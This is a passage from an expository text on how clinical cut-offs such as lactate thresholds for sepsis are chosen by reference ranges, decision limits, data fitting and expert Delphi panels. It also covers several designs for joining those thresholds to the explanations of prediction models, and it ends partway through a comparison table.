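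Lactate has cut-offs of all three kinds. University of Michigan's *Blood Gas Reference Ranges* (2015) gives a resting range of 0.5 to 2.2 mmol/L and lists values above 5 as critical. For septic shock, the Sepsis-3 task force lowered the decision limit from 4 to 2 mmol/L. *Failure to Clear Intermediate Lactate Levels in Ward Patients* calls this change controversial because it rested on a non-unanimous expert vote. *Serum Copeptin levels in the emergency department predict major clinical outcomes*, a study of injured adults, used Youden's index to fit two lactate cut-offs, one for detecting severe injury and one for predicting hospital admission.

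| Lactate cut-off (mmol/L) | Kind | Purpose | Is the invented patient's 2.3 above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | fitted to data | detect severe injury | yes |
| 2 | decision limit | identify septic shock (since 2016) | yes |
| 2.2 | reference limit | describe healthy people at rest | yes |
| 2.60 | fitted to data | predict admission after injury | no |
| 4 | decision limit | identify septic shock (earlier criteria) | no |
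| 5 | critical value | alert staff to a dangerous result | no |

The two fitted cut-offs come from the same test in the same patients, but they differ by a whole unit because the researchers fitted them to different outcomes. Fitting also performed only slightly better than the usual limit of 2. For severe injury, lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1.61 raised sensitivity from 64% to 82% but reduced specificity from 63% to 48%, so Youden's index rose only from 0.27 to 0.30.

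The Sepsis-3 task force chose a lactate threshold of 2 mmol/L after comparing how well three cut-offs predicted death in hospital among about 18,800 patients in an international sepsis registry.

| Lactate above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mmol/L | 82.5% | 22.4% | 0.05 |
| 3 mmol/L | 58.1% | 52.2% | 0.10 |
| 4 mmol/L | 43.2% | 69.7% | 0.13 |

Youden's index is highest at a lactate threshold of 4, but the task force chose 2 because it wanted high sensitivity and the lowest lactate that carried a greater risk of death independently of other factors. That choice required a clinical judgement about which errors matter more, which the data could inform but not settle.

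### What a panel has to settle

Suppose the hospital in the running example asks a panel of clinicians to write the thresholds for its sepsis display. The panel first has to choose the covariates. It can start with the model's inputs, but one of them, age, has no sensible cut-off for sepsis, and mental state matters whether or not the model uses it. The panel then needs much more than a number for each covariate. Its entry for lactate might look like this.

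| Decision | Invented panel's entry for lactate |
|---|---|
| Direction | higher values support sepsis |
| Units and sample | mmol/L, venous blood |
| Time window | latest result in the 6 hours before the flag |
| Supports | above 2 |
| Neutral | 2 or below |
| Contradicts | no value |
| Exceptions | cirrhosis or an adrenaline infusion: show the value without a label |
| No result in the window | show "not measured" |
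| Source and date | Sepsis-3 criteria for septic shock, 2016; panel review, 2026 |

The type of blood sample can change the label. Samaraweera, Gibbons and colleagues (2017), in *Arterial versus venous lactate*, compared the two measurements in 60 children with sepsis, taking the arterial sample within an hour of the venous one. The results agreed closely up to 2 mmol/L but poorly above it, with limits of agreement of ±1.90 mmol/L. A child with a venous lactate of 3 mmol/L could therefore have an arterial lactate anywhere from about 1 to about 5 mmol/L.

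Some cut-offs apply only at a certain stage of care. *Prognosis of patients excluded by the definition of septic shock* emphasises that the 2 mmol/L in the septic shock criteria refers to lactate measured after the patient has received fluids, not when staff first recognise the shock. A ward display that compares the latest result with 2 mmol/L will often apply the cut-off earlier than the task force intended. The panel may still decide that 2 mmol/L is reasonable, but it can't cite Sepsis-3 as proof.

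A covariate may need more than one cut-off. The original version of SOFA, a score for organ failure in intensive care, divides the platelet count into five grades, with boundaries at 150, 100, 50 and 20 thousand per cubic millimetre (*The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*). A panel could likewise use 2 and 4 mmol/L for lactate and label the values between them as weak support. Lowering the lactate limit for septic shock from 4 to 2 mmol/L created such a middle group, for which earlier guidelines had offered no advice on management. Temperature needs an upper and a lower cut-off because both fever and a low temperature can accompany sepsis.

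The right cut-off can also depend on the patient. *Lactate, an Essential Metabolic Marker in the Diagnosis and Management* gives an upper reference value in capillary blood of 3.5 mmol/L up to two months of age and 2.4 mmol/L after the age of two, so a lactate of 3 mmol/L is normal for a newborn and raised for a six-year-old. The liver clears lactate from the blood, so patients with cirrhosis may need a separate threshold. Smith, Choi and colleagues (2024) considered the evidence for 2 mmol/L in cirrhosis insufficient, so they studied septic shock in patients with and without cirrhosis in *Serum lactate and mean arterial pressure thresholds in patients with cirrhosis*. Treatment can also distort a reading. Adrenaline raises lactate, and drugs that support the circulation can restore normal blood pressure while the tissues still lack blood.

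However, each extra subgroup needs its own data. A laboratory using 120 healthy people per reference interval would have to recruit 960 to set separate limits for four age bands in each sex. Panels therefore often have to choose between a threshold that fits the patient poorly and one based on data from very few people.

Missing values are common enough to need their own rule. In the records the Sepsis-3 task force examined, staff had measured lactate in only 9% of infected patients in one hospital network and in 57% in another, which had introduced a sepsis improvement programme. If a display treated "not measured" as "not raised", it would have given most infected patients in the first network a reassuring label because nobody had ordered the test.

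Laboratories already have practices that cover the last row of the table. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, requires laboratories to report limits suited to the patient's age and sex beside every result, and to add a comment when the limits do not come from the national document. *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database* says that laboratories must review their intervals when a testing procedure changes. A hospital that changes its lactate analyser would have the same reason to review the lactate threshold in its display.

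### When a value is not above the threshold

The invented panel left the "contradicts" row empty. Under the simplest labelling rule, a lactate of 1.9 contradicts sepsis because it isn't above 2. But *Relative hyperlactatemia and hospital mortality in critically ill patients* gives the normal level in unstressed people as about 1.0 mmol/L, so 1.9 is nearly double that. The sepsis registry included 3,985 patients who had low blood pressure after fluids and needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure, but whose lactate was 2 or below. Of these, 30.1% died in hospital, compared with 42.3% of similar patients with a lactate above 2. The lower lactate went with a lower death rate, but it wasn't evidence that those patients were not seriously ill.

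A measurement may also be normal because the patient's disease does not affect it, as *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* notes about electrical tests of eyesight. The invented patient's temperature of 37.1 °C does not rule out sepsis, because many people with sepsis have no fever.

A panel needs a separate cut-off to justify the word "contradicts", and evidence that values beyond it are clearly more common in people without the disease than in people with it (a likelihood ratio well below 1). Values between the two cut-offs are neutral. Without such evidence, the covariate should have no "contradicts" label.

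A neutral zone can also allow for error in the measurement and in the limit. The paper on eyesight tests suggests that results within the confidence interval of a reference limit may count as indeterminate. When laboratories derive the limit from few people, the interval is wide and many patients fall inside it, and the paper finds no clear guidance on what to do about them. Gounden and Moodley observe that a single measurement also stands for a range of possible values, and that accredited laboratories must state their measurement uncertainty if a clinician asks. Most clinicians probably don't know they can ask. A panel could request the figure and make the neutral zone at least that wide.

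A neutral zone would probably include the invented patient's systolic pressure of 104 mmHg, which is only 4 mmHg above the cut-off. With temperature also neutral, the list would contain two covariates that support sepsis and none that contradict it.

### How experts reach agreement

Panels often use the Delphi method to agree on a threshold. The experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually without knowing who said what. Organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing or enough people agree. The separate questionnaires are meant to stop a senior or talkative member from deciding the result.

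For example, Leone, Myatra and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical criteria for the definition of refractory septic shock*, invited 57 experts to help define this condition, in which shock persists despite treatment. Fifty-six took part in five rounds. A statement counted as agreed if at least 75% of the panel chose one of the top three levels on a seven-point scale, and as rejected if 75% chose one of the bottom three. Of 34 proposed statements, 13 reached consensus.

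Amro and Rimawi (2026), in *When Does Septic Shock Become Refractory?*, report that 94.6% of their panel supported lactate as a criterion. The panel split between thresholds of 2 and 4 mmol/L, however, so the definition refers only to "persistently elevated" lactate. A decade earlier, 88% of voters in the Sepsis-3 task force's first round wanted raised lactate in the criteria for septic shock, but they could not agree on a cut-off until they had seen the registry data.

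The refractory shock panel did agree on a dose for drugs that raise blood pressure, the equivalent of more than 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Exactly 75.0% of the experts (42 of 56) agreed, which was the minimum required, so with one more dissenter the definition would have had no dose either. That minimum is also a convention, since the Sepsis-3 task force accepted anything above 65%. Amro and Rimawi caution that the dose reflects expert opinion, not a proven turning point in the illness. *Clinical criteria for the definition of refractory septic shock* (2026), the announcement from ESICM, one of the two societies behind the project, acknowledges that the criteria need testing in patients before anyone adopts them. *The evolution of sepsis care* notes that the 2026 sepsis guidelines leave them out.

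Other panels have then tested their choices. In a consensus statement on the updated SOFA-2 score, Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) combined Delphi rounds among 60 experts with data on 3.34 million patients, and changed some cut-offs in response to the evidence. They also added alternative measurements for hospitals that lack certain tests. In *Refractory septic shock in children*, Morin, Ray and colleagues (2016) asked 114 children's intensive-care specialists about clinical cases in two rounds, then studied past patients. Asking about cases helps because doctors judge patients every day, but few are used to naming a cut-off in the abstract.

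Delphi is a form of structured expert elicitation, a family of methods that collect and record judgements using a fixed procedure. Some of the other methods ask each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best estimate. If a doctor answers "2, but anything from 1.5 to 4 would be defensible", that range may suggest how wide the neutral zone should be.

### What disagreement can tell the reader

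When a panel votes on a threshold, the single number that results doesn't show how much the members disagreed. Suppose that in a panel of twelve, seven members would count a lactate above 2 mmol/L as support for sepsis, one would start at 2.5, and four at 4. The median is 2, so a display that used it would label the invented patient's 2.3 "supports" without qualification. It could instead show "supports (7 of 12 panel members)". The count would be 8 at 3 mmol/L and 12 above 4, so the doctor could see how disputed the label is at each value. When a panel is as divided as the one on refractory shock, the display could show the lactate with no label.

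It helps to know why the members disagree. Those who prefer 4 may have intensive care in mind, where a lactate of 2.3 is unremarkable. If so, the panel could write a separate threshold for each setting. Or they may be more worried about unnecessary antibiotics, which is a difference in values that more data on lactate would not resolve.

Doctors can also differ over how findings combine. Asking about every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2026) reduce the number of questions by assuming that an expert's rule is monotone. In the sepsis case, this means a more worrying value on any one finding never makes the expert less worried overall.

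Three findings, such as raised lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure, can be present or absent in eight combinations. If a doctor says that raised lactate alone justifies an urgent review, so must all four combinations that include it. If she adds that fast breathing and low blood pressure together do not justify one when lactate is normal, then none of the other four combinations does, and two answers have settled all eight cases. Most rules need more than two questions, but the method saves more questions as the number of findings grows. It also works for ordered categories such as "contradicts", "neutral" and "supports". If a colleague answers the second question differently, the panel knows exactly which patients the two doctors would treat differently.

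Covariates often have to be redefined to make them monotonic with risk. Raw temperature is not, because a rise from 35 to 37 °C is reassuring and a rise from 37 to 39 °C is not. The panel could ask about distance from normal temperature instead. Kovalerchuk and Fegley use a language model to suggest factors and rephrase them in this way, but leave the judgements to the expert.

### Cut-offs proposed by language models

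*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a language model a larger role. Its program, AgentScore, builds short checklists in which every rule is worth one point. The language model receives a description of the dataset and summary statistics, but no individual records, and proposes rules in a restricted format, such as whether a variable is above or below a number. The main experiments used GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

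Ordinary code then tests each proposed rule on patient data. It discards rules that barely separate patients who had the outcome from those who did not, and rules that select nearly the same patients as one already kept. A second language-model agent removes rules that make no clinical sense. A third agent assembles the checklist, and the code uses Youden's index to choose how many points count as high risk.

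One of the resulting checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It relies mainly on FEV1, the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the predicted value. A patient gets one point for each of the following:

- a fall in FEV1 of at least 15% from the best value in five years
- an FEV1 of 50% or less
- an FEV1 of 30% or less
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

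Two points mean high risk. The cut-offs are round numbers that a clinician could remember. Anyone with an FEV1 of 30% or less meets two of the rules, so the checklist includes a simple threshold that specialists already use.

Across eight prediction tasks, AgentScore's mean area under the ROC curve was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, 0.73 for decision trees and 0.62 for an earlier method of building one-point checklists. When the researchers removed the tests and let the language model write the checklist unaided, the mean fell to 0.59, so much of AgentScore's performance came from checking the proposals against data. A cut-off that only seems right to a language model, or perhaps to a clinician, may predict very little.

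Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed 18 clinicians from six countries AgentScore's checklists next to those of a rival method that gives rules different weights. The clinicians judged AgentScore's closer to guideline-style reasoning in 85% of comparisons. They were told to assume that both methods predicted equally well, so their answers concern plausibility and ease of use. The checklists were built to predict events such as death, a long stay or the need for a treatment. A cut-off that predicts death does not necessarily support a particular diagnosis, so a panel writing threshold labels would have to treat such rules as candidates for discussion.

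### The case for and against expert thresholds

Expert thresholds have practical advantages over fitted ones. A doctor already knows "lactate above 2" from her training and can check it against the chart in seconds. If she thinks it is wrong for her patients, she can ask who chose it and why, and the hospital can change it without retraining the model. Many expert thresholds are also tied to a decision, such as diagnosing diabetes at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, whereas a fitted lactate threshold of 1.61 has no agreed consequence.

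Clinicians may also keep a poor threshold because it is familiar. The first two sets of international sepsis definitions counted a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg as low, and *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, a paper on research priorities, calls the choice of 90 arbitrary. The two-hour glucose limit was kept in 1997 largely because earlier studies had used it. Once guidelines, trials and software share a cut-off, changing it is difficult whether or not it is right.

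A threshold may also fit the population it was derived from better than a hospital's own patients. Gounden and Moodley report that many laboratories use reference intervals derived largely from American and European populations. Local intervals are hard to find in Africa, where a 2022 review of published intervals found 80 usable studies from 20 countries, with 23 of the studies from Ethiopia. Even an international decision limit can conflict with local data. *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume* found that the World Health Organization's cut-off for anaemia, 110 g/L of haemoglobin, was above the lower limit of the healthy range in a diverse group of Canadian children under three. The cut-off would therefore classify some healthy children as anaemic.

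The mismatch can also arise because some apparently healthy people have undetected illness. *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China* found that the upper reference limits for cholesterol, triglycerides and uric acid in healthy adults were higher than the experts' decision limits. The gap narrowed when the researchers reduced the influence of people with signs of metabolic disease, which suggests that undetected illness among the volunteers explained part of it. If a hospital finds that many apparently healthy local people exceed a threshold, the threshold may be wrong for them, or many of them may be at risk. To find out which, the hospital would have to follow such people and see who becomes ill.

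## How are the thresholds joined to the model's output?

Once the panel has chosen its thresholds, the hospital's developers must decide where to apply them. They can use the thresholds to recode the data before training the model, or add them to the explanation after the model has given its score. They can also have the model estimate clinical quantities that a doctor compares with a cut-off, or check the patient's chart without using the model. The line "lactate 2.3, above 2" could appear on the screen under any of these designs, but the threshold of 2 does not always affect the score.

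### Recoding covariates before training

In the first design, developers replace each measurement with a clinical category, such as "lactate above 2", and train the model on the categories. When a new patient arrives, the software recodes the record in the same way and calculates the score from the categories alone.

Suppose the hospital retrains the invented sepsis model this way. Age remains a number because the panel set no threshold for it. The reference patient is 60, has all other values on the normal side of their cut-offs, and again has log-odds of -3.0.

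| Input | Patient | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate 22 or more | yes | 1.1 | +1.10 |
| Lactate above 2 | yes | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| Age | 71 | 0.02 per year | +0.22 |
| Systolic pressure 100 or less | no | 1.2 | 0 |
| Temperature above 38 or below 36 | no | 0.6 | 0 |

The patient's log-odds are -0.78, a probability of 0.314, which is just enough for a flag. In the original model, the pressure of 104 mmHg raised the score by 0.48. Here it contributes nothing, because 104 and the old reference of 120 fall in the same category. If the reference were the average ward patient instead, the pressure would lower the score. For example, if 20% of the ward's patients have a pressure of 100 or less, the contribution is 1.2 × (0 - 0.2) = -0.24, which agrees with the label "contradicts".

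The model in this design uses the clinicians' own cut-offs, so an explanation such as "a lactate above 2 mmol/L raised the score by 0.9" can be true. But the thresholds become hard to change, because if the panel moves the lactate cut-off to 4 mmol/L, the developers have to retrain and retest the model.

The clinicians also control only the categories, while the training data determine whether each category raises or lowers the score, and past treatment can distort those data. Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, recount a well-known case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had given these patients extra attention, and more of them had survived. Missing results can cause a similar problem: if "lactate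 not measured" is a category, the model may associate it with lower risk, because doctors tend to order the test for patients who worry them.

Recoding measurements does not necessarily make a model less accurate. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, cite earlier work that fed clinically defined thresholds into a prediction system without losing performance, but their own system keeps the measurements as numbers.

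### Adding thresholds to the contributions

The second design keeps the continuous model. A method such as SHAP calculates each covariate's contribution, other software compares each value with its threshold, and the display shows both. One line for the invented patient might read "respiratory rate 24: raised the score by 0.96; above the cut-off of 22".

Both halves of that line are true, but joining them with "because" would be wrong. The original model has no cut-off at 22, and a rate of 21, on the normal side, would still have raised the score by 0.60. The two halves can also conflict, since a lactate of 2.3 could lower the score relative to an intensive-care reference and still be labelled "supports".

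NEURON adds a language model to this design. It predicts whether an intensive-care patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and it produces an explanation as follows:

1. A classifier calculates the risk from 18 clinical variables and from features based on SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical terms.
2. SHAP calculates the contributions, and the software ranks them by size and notes their direction.
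3. Ordinary code compares the patient's values with published thresholds and records the status of each.
4. The same code writes out the main contributions, values and statuses, so that the language model does not have to work them out.
5. The language model receives this text together with the SNOMED CT information, short reference notes on each variable and the patient's clinical notes. It writes a section on each source and a closing interpretation.

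The SNOMED CT features improved prediction a little. Across four types of classifier, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77.

The thresholds come from the literature, where several served a different purpose. The limits of 130 beats a minute for heart rate and 30 breaths a minute for respiratory rate come from a study of vital signs before cardiac arrest in hospital. The limit of 3.0 for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, comes from a study of bleeding in elderly Japanese patients taking warfarin. In NEURON's own data, the average heart rate was 89 among patients who died and 85 among those who survived. A rate of 130 is more than two standard deviations above both averages, so very few patients would reach it. A heart rate of 105 could therefore raise a patient's predicted risk while the status shown beside it remained "normal".

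The closing interpretation makes it harder to separate the factors behind the model's score from the patient's condition. The instructions forbid the language model to mention SHAP, attributions or coefficients. In a published example, the interpretation attributes the patient's high risk to raised blood urea, low urine output, low oxygen and acute respiratory failure. Acute respiratory failure is not one of the 18 variables and may have come from the clinical notes or the SNOMED CT codes. A doctor who read only the interpretation could not tell which findings had affected the score.

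Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared NEURON's narratives with plain text versions of the SHAP output. They repeated the test 30 times, and each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Quality | SHAP text | NEURON narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Almost all of the improvement is in how sensible and useful the text seemed, and hardly any is in faithfulness. One language model wrote the narratives and another rated them. No clinician had rated them, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to ask some. They report that the writing model sometimes added outside information despite the rules. In some runs, a smaller model they tried wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when neither drug had been given. They recommend using the narratives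 alongside SHAP rather than in place of it.

A simpler way to add clinical context is to quote a guideline. In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) built a dashboard for people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. It shows the predicted risk of chronic kidney disease within a year, the contributions from SHAP, and a list of questions with answers from the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. One question is what to do for a patient whose A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, is above 10%, and the answer is a guideline passage on starting insulin early.

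The language models that searched the guidelines often returned passages on the wrong kind of subject, so Chari and colleagues filtered the answers with a medical vocabulary and added separate code to compare numbers. A panel of four clinicians tried the dashboard individually, each with three patients, and found the added context valuable.

The kidney model uses only age group, sex and diagnosis codes. A1C is not an input, so the 10% cut-off cannot explain the predicted risk. The cut-off is also a threshold for treating diabetes, and is of little use in predicting whether this patient will develop kidney disease. A display can avoid confusion by marking which values on the screen the model used.

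### Predicting through clinical quantities

In the third design, the model estimates quantities that doctors want to know but that are hard to measure, and the doctor compares the estimates with familiar cut-offs. For example, measuring cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, usually requires an invasive procedure, so the model estimates it from data that are easier to collect.

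In the strict version, the model first estimates the clinical quantities, then calculates the score from those estimates alone. An explanation can therefore cite an estimated cardiac output of 3.2 litres a minute as a reason the score rose. A doctor who has a measured value can enter it in place of the estimate and see how the score changes. The estimate could still be wrong, and an accurate explanation of the score would then misdescribe the patient.

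Raghu, Guttag and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence*, built a looser version. Their data came from 3,728 patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation at Massachusetts General Hospital, 9.7% of whom died within six months. A neural network takes each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), heart rate, blood pressure and a few other characteristics. It estimates the patient's risk of death and five other quantities, including cardiac output and vascular resistance (how strongly the blood vessels oppose blood flow).

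Only about 20% of patients had a recorded resistance, so the researchers could not simply train the network on correct answers. They trained it to satisfy three conditions at once. The predicted risk should match who died, and the five quantities should be typical of patients at that risk. The quantities should also reproduce the patient's measured heart rate and blood pressure in a standard model of the circulation:

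$$C\frac{dP}{dt} + \frac{P}{R} = I(t)$$

Here P is the blood pressure, R the resistance, C the elasticity of the arteries and I(t) the flow from the heart at time t. For the condition about risk, each quantity z has the distribution

$$p(z \mid \pi) = \pi\, f_1(z) + (1-\pi)\, f_0(z)$$

where π is the predicted risk, and the curves f₁ and f₀ describe the quantity in patients who died and in patients who survived. If the network predicts a high risk, training therefore favours estimates that are common among patients who died.

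The researchers used smooth curves because they considered them more realistic than hard cut-offs for most relationships between a clinical quantity and risk. They used a cut-off only to check the results. For the 80% or so of patients with a measured cardiac output, they tested whether the network put each patient on the correct side of 4 litres a minute, the lower limit of normal. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78. Adding the extra outputs to the network reduced its accuracy in predicting death only slightly, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.75 to 0.74.

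Too few patients had measurements of the other quantities for a similar check, so the researchers instead showed that the estimates reproduced systolic pressure with a median error of 1.6 mmHg. This is weaker evidence, because the network had received the blood pressure as an input and different estimates can produce the same pressure. Average pressure is roughly flow multiplied by resistance, so estimates of half the true flow and double the true resistance would give the same pressure as the true values.

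The examples show why clinicians might still prefer this kind of output. For one high-risk patient, a standard method of calculating contributions gave weight to a heart rate of 80, which is normal and suggests no action. The network estimated that the same patient had a low cardiac output and a high resistance, both of which doctors can treat. In another case, the network wrongly predicted a low risk for a patient who later died. Both estimates were barely within the normal range, so labels reading "normal" would have hidden the one sign that this patient needed closer monitoring.

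However, the network produces the risk and the five estimates in parallel. Correcting the cardiac output estimate would therefore leave the risk unchanged, whereas in the strict version it would change the risk. Raghu and colleagues call the estimates "supporting evidence" and avoid the word "explanation" because nothing guarantees that the estimates caused the prediction.

The mortality study by Elshawi and Al-Mallah used data from 34,212 people who had taken a treadmill test in Detroit. It uses broader clinical concepts, such as hypertension and obesity, which do contain cut-offs. Each concept is a list of findings and applies to any patient with at least one of them. For example, "obesity/diabetes" applies to anyone with a body mass index above 30, a glycated haemoglobin (A1C) above 7, a diagnosis of diabetes or treatment for it.

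A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, makes the prediction from the original data without using the concepts. To explain one prediction, the method works much like LIME with clinical bins, except that it samples 1,000 real people, recodes them into concepts and fits a small decision tree to the forest's predictions. The small trees agreed with the forest for 88% of the sampled people, so an explanation in terms of concepts can misstate what the forest would predict. While the method assembled the concepts, a simulation replaced live feedback from clinicians, accepting each proposed finding if it matched a list that Al-Mallah had compiled.

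Overlapping definitions can also produce impossible advice. In one example, the tree attributes a high risk to hypertension, obesity and dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats), and indicates that the risk would be low without the dyslipidaemia. But under the published definitions, a body mass index above 30 is enough for both obesity and dyslipidaemia. A patient with an index of 33 meets both definitions even if their blood fats are normal, so they cannot lose the dyslipidaemia and still count as obese.

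### Checking the chart separately

In the fourth design, a program retrieves the patient's latest values, compares them with the thresholds and shows the labels beside the flag. It never queries the model. This design produced the first table of labels for the invented sepsis patient.

For some classifiers there is no other simple way to show clinical covariates. A model that reads an ECG receives only voltages, so none of its score can be attributed to a heart measurement from an ultrasound scan. Developers can highlight the parts of the ECG that influenced the score. But Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues (2026), in *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure*, point out that a highlighted segment may reflect either the heart's activity or measurement noise, with no clear way to tell which.

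They looked instead for measurements that rise and fall with the model's score. The study covered 8,147 patients at Akershus University Hospital in Norway, each of whom had an ECG and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) within three days. The model had learned to detect heart failure from diagnosis codes and a blood test, without echocardiograms. The table shows how strongly some measurements correlated with its score, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 or -1 means a perfect one.

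| Echocardiographic measurement | Rank correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Global longitudinal strain (lengthwise shortening of the heart muscle) | 0.57 |
| Ejection fraction (share of blood pumped out with each beat) | -0.45 |
| Left atrial volume | 0.43 |
| Pressure in the lung arteries | 0.40 |
| Cardiac index (cardiac output adjusted for body size) | -0.06 |

Strain is a negative number that moves towards zero as the heart weakens, so its correlation is positive. The score also tended to change near familiar cut-offs. Patients with an ejection fraction above 55% had low scores, and those below 40% had consistently high ones. The relationships were similar in 36,286 patients from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, although the scores there were higher overall.

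A hospital could use these results to design a checklist. For a flagged patient whose ejection fraction is 38%, it might show "ejection fraction 38%, below 40: supports heart failure". This label is good evidence about the patient, but it does not explain why the model flagged them. If a technician found a mistake and corrected the ejection fraction to 58%, the label would change but the model's score would not. The label and the score are related because a weak heart affects both the scan and the ECG, but in this patient the model may have responded to another feature of the ECG or to noise.

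Even the strongest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in how patients rank on the score (0.57² = 0.32). Two patients with identical scans can therefore have very different scores, yet the checklist would be the same for both. Stenhede and colleagues acknowledge that group-level findings do not capture everything that drives an individual prediction.

A checklist of this kind has one advantage over the other designs because it can contain information the model has not used. The ECG model does not use the scan, so a low ejection fraction gives the doctor a further reason to suspect heart failure. But the sepsis model has already used the lactate. If the doctor sees a score of 0.375 and then raises her own estimate because lactate "supports" sepsis, she counts the lactate twice.

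An ejection fraction of 58% is weak grounds for the label "contradicts", because about half of patients with heart failure have a normal ejection fraction. Among patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, the ECG score still correlated with strain (0.37) and with lung artery pressure (0.37). The model may therefore have detected a form of the disease that a checklist based on ejection fraction would miss.

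### Joining several cut-offs into one rule

A rule that combines several cut-offs can show that two findings matter more together, which a list of separate labels cannot do. Luo (2016), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results*, describes an early system that explained predictions with such rules. One of its rules is that a patient who has taken an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug) and has had a body mass index of 35 or more in the past three years will be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within a year.

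The system uses two models. The first makes the prediction and can be as complicated as its developers like. The second is a set of rules that software derives by searching past patient records for combinations of findings that often preceded the disease. When the first model flags a patient, the system displays rules that the patient matches. It never examines how the first model reached its answer.

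In the diabetes study, the search produced 178,814 rules. Removing redundant ones left 2,601. A diabetes specialist then marked which ranges of each variable made clinical sense, reducing the total to 415. The software had already chosen the cut-offs to fit the data, so he approved ranges rather than setting them. Few clinicians would have proposed some of the resulting thresholds, such as 23 or more recorded diagnoses in three years, but two other doctors judged about 98% of the final rules clinically meaningful.

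Luo reports that the system explained 87.4% of the correct predictions of diabetes. In *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, Luo, Johnson and colleagues (2020) report that a later version for asthma explained 89.7% of correctly predicted hospital visits (391 of 436). In both studies, "explained" means that the patient matched at least one rule.

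This standard is easy to meet. With more than 124,000 asthma rules, the average patient whose hospital visit the model correctly predicted matched 974 of them, and one matched 9,223. Many of the rules were near-duplicates. The percentages also leave out false alarms. The asthma model flagged the 10% of patients with the highest risk, or about 1,900 people, of whom roughly 1,500 did not have a hospital visit. The system would look for rules matching these patients too, and a clinician would not know which flags were false alarms.

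Matching a rule also does not determine what the model predicts. Suppose two patients both take an ACE inhibitor and have a body mass index of 36, but only the first has high blood sugar. A model that takes blood sugar into account might flag only the first. The system would show the rule about the drug and body mass index for that patient, although the second patient also matches it and the rule omits blood sugar, which led to the different predictions.

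Luo's diabetes figures suggest that such cases are common. The model correctly flagged 84.4% of the patients who were later diagnosed, and 87.4% of these correctly flagged patients matched a rule, which is 73.8% of everyone diagnosed. But 80.3% of everyone diagnosed matched a rule, so the other 6.5 percentage points must come from the 15.6% whom the model missed. About two in five of the missed patients therefore matched a rule that would have been offered as an explanation if the model had flagged them.

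Developers could make the rules describe the model by searching for them in its predictions instead of in the patients' outcomes. A rule's confidence is the share of matching patients who have the result it predicts, and Luo required at least 50%. That result is developing the disease for rules about outcomes, and would be getting flagged by the model for rules about predictions. A rule about predictions with 99% confidence would leave few pairs of patients like the one above.

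Rules can also be used to record how a program reached a recommendation. In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) added such a system to a program that scores patients for dengue, malaria and influenza using a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts that links findings to diseases. The explanation system takes the scores as given and applies written rules to the findings. For example, it recommends a key dengue test if the test is missing and the hospital's policy lists it. The system saves the rule, the facts used and their source so that a reader can trace the recommendation.

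The system separates three things that a list of labels can easily merge: whether staff measured a finding, how completely the data represent it, and whether it counts towards the disease. One patient's concentrated blood matched dengue, but their measured white cell count did not, and two confirmatory tests were missing. A display that showed both the white cell count and the tests as "no evidence" would hide that only the tests remained to be done.

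When Das and colleagues had the system treat unmatched and partly represented findings as missing, its recommendations changed in 20 of 90 cases. The system proposed ten tests that looked unnecessary and dropped ten requests for urgent review because it no longer recognised a warning sign that was in the record. Their audit checked whether the records were complete and consistent, not whether the medical rules were right. Clinicians had reviewed only the policy on recommendations. The saved rules cover only the steps after scoring, so they explain the recommended tests better than the disease scores.

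### The designs compared

The table lists the two versions of the third design separately because only the strict version calculates the score from the clinical quantities. Rules that software derives from patients' outcomes belong with the separate checklist.

| Design | Example | Do the thresholds affect the score? | What the explanation can claim | If clinicians change a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
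| Recode before training | invented sepsis model with "lactate above 2" as an input | yes | being above the cut-off raised or lowered the score | retrain and retest the model |
| Add thresholds to contributions | NEURON | no | how much each value moved the score and, separately, which side of the cut-off it is on | update the labels |
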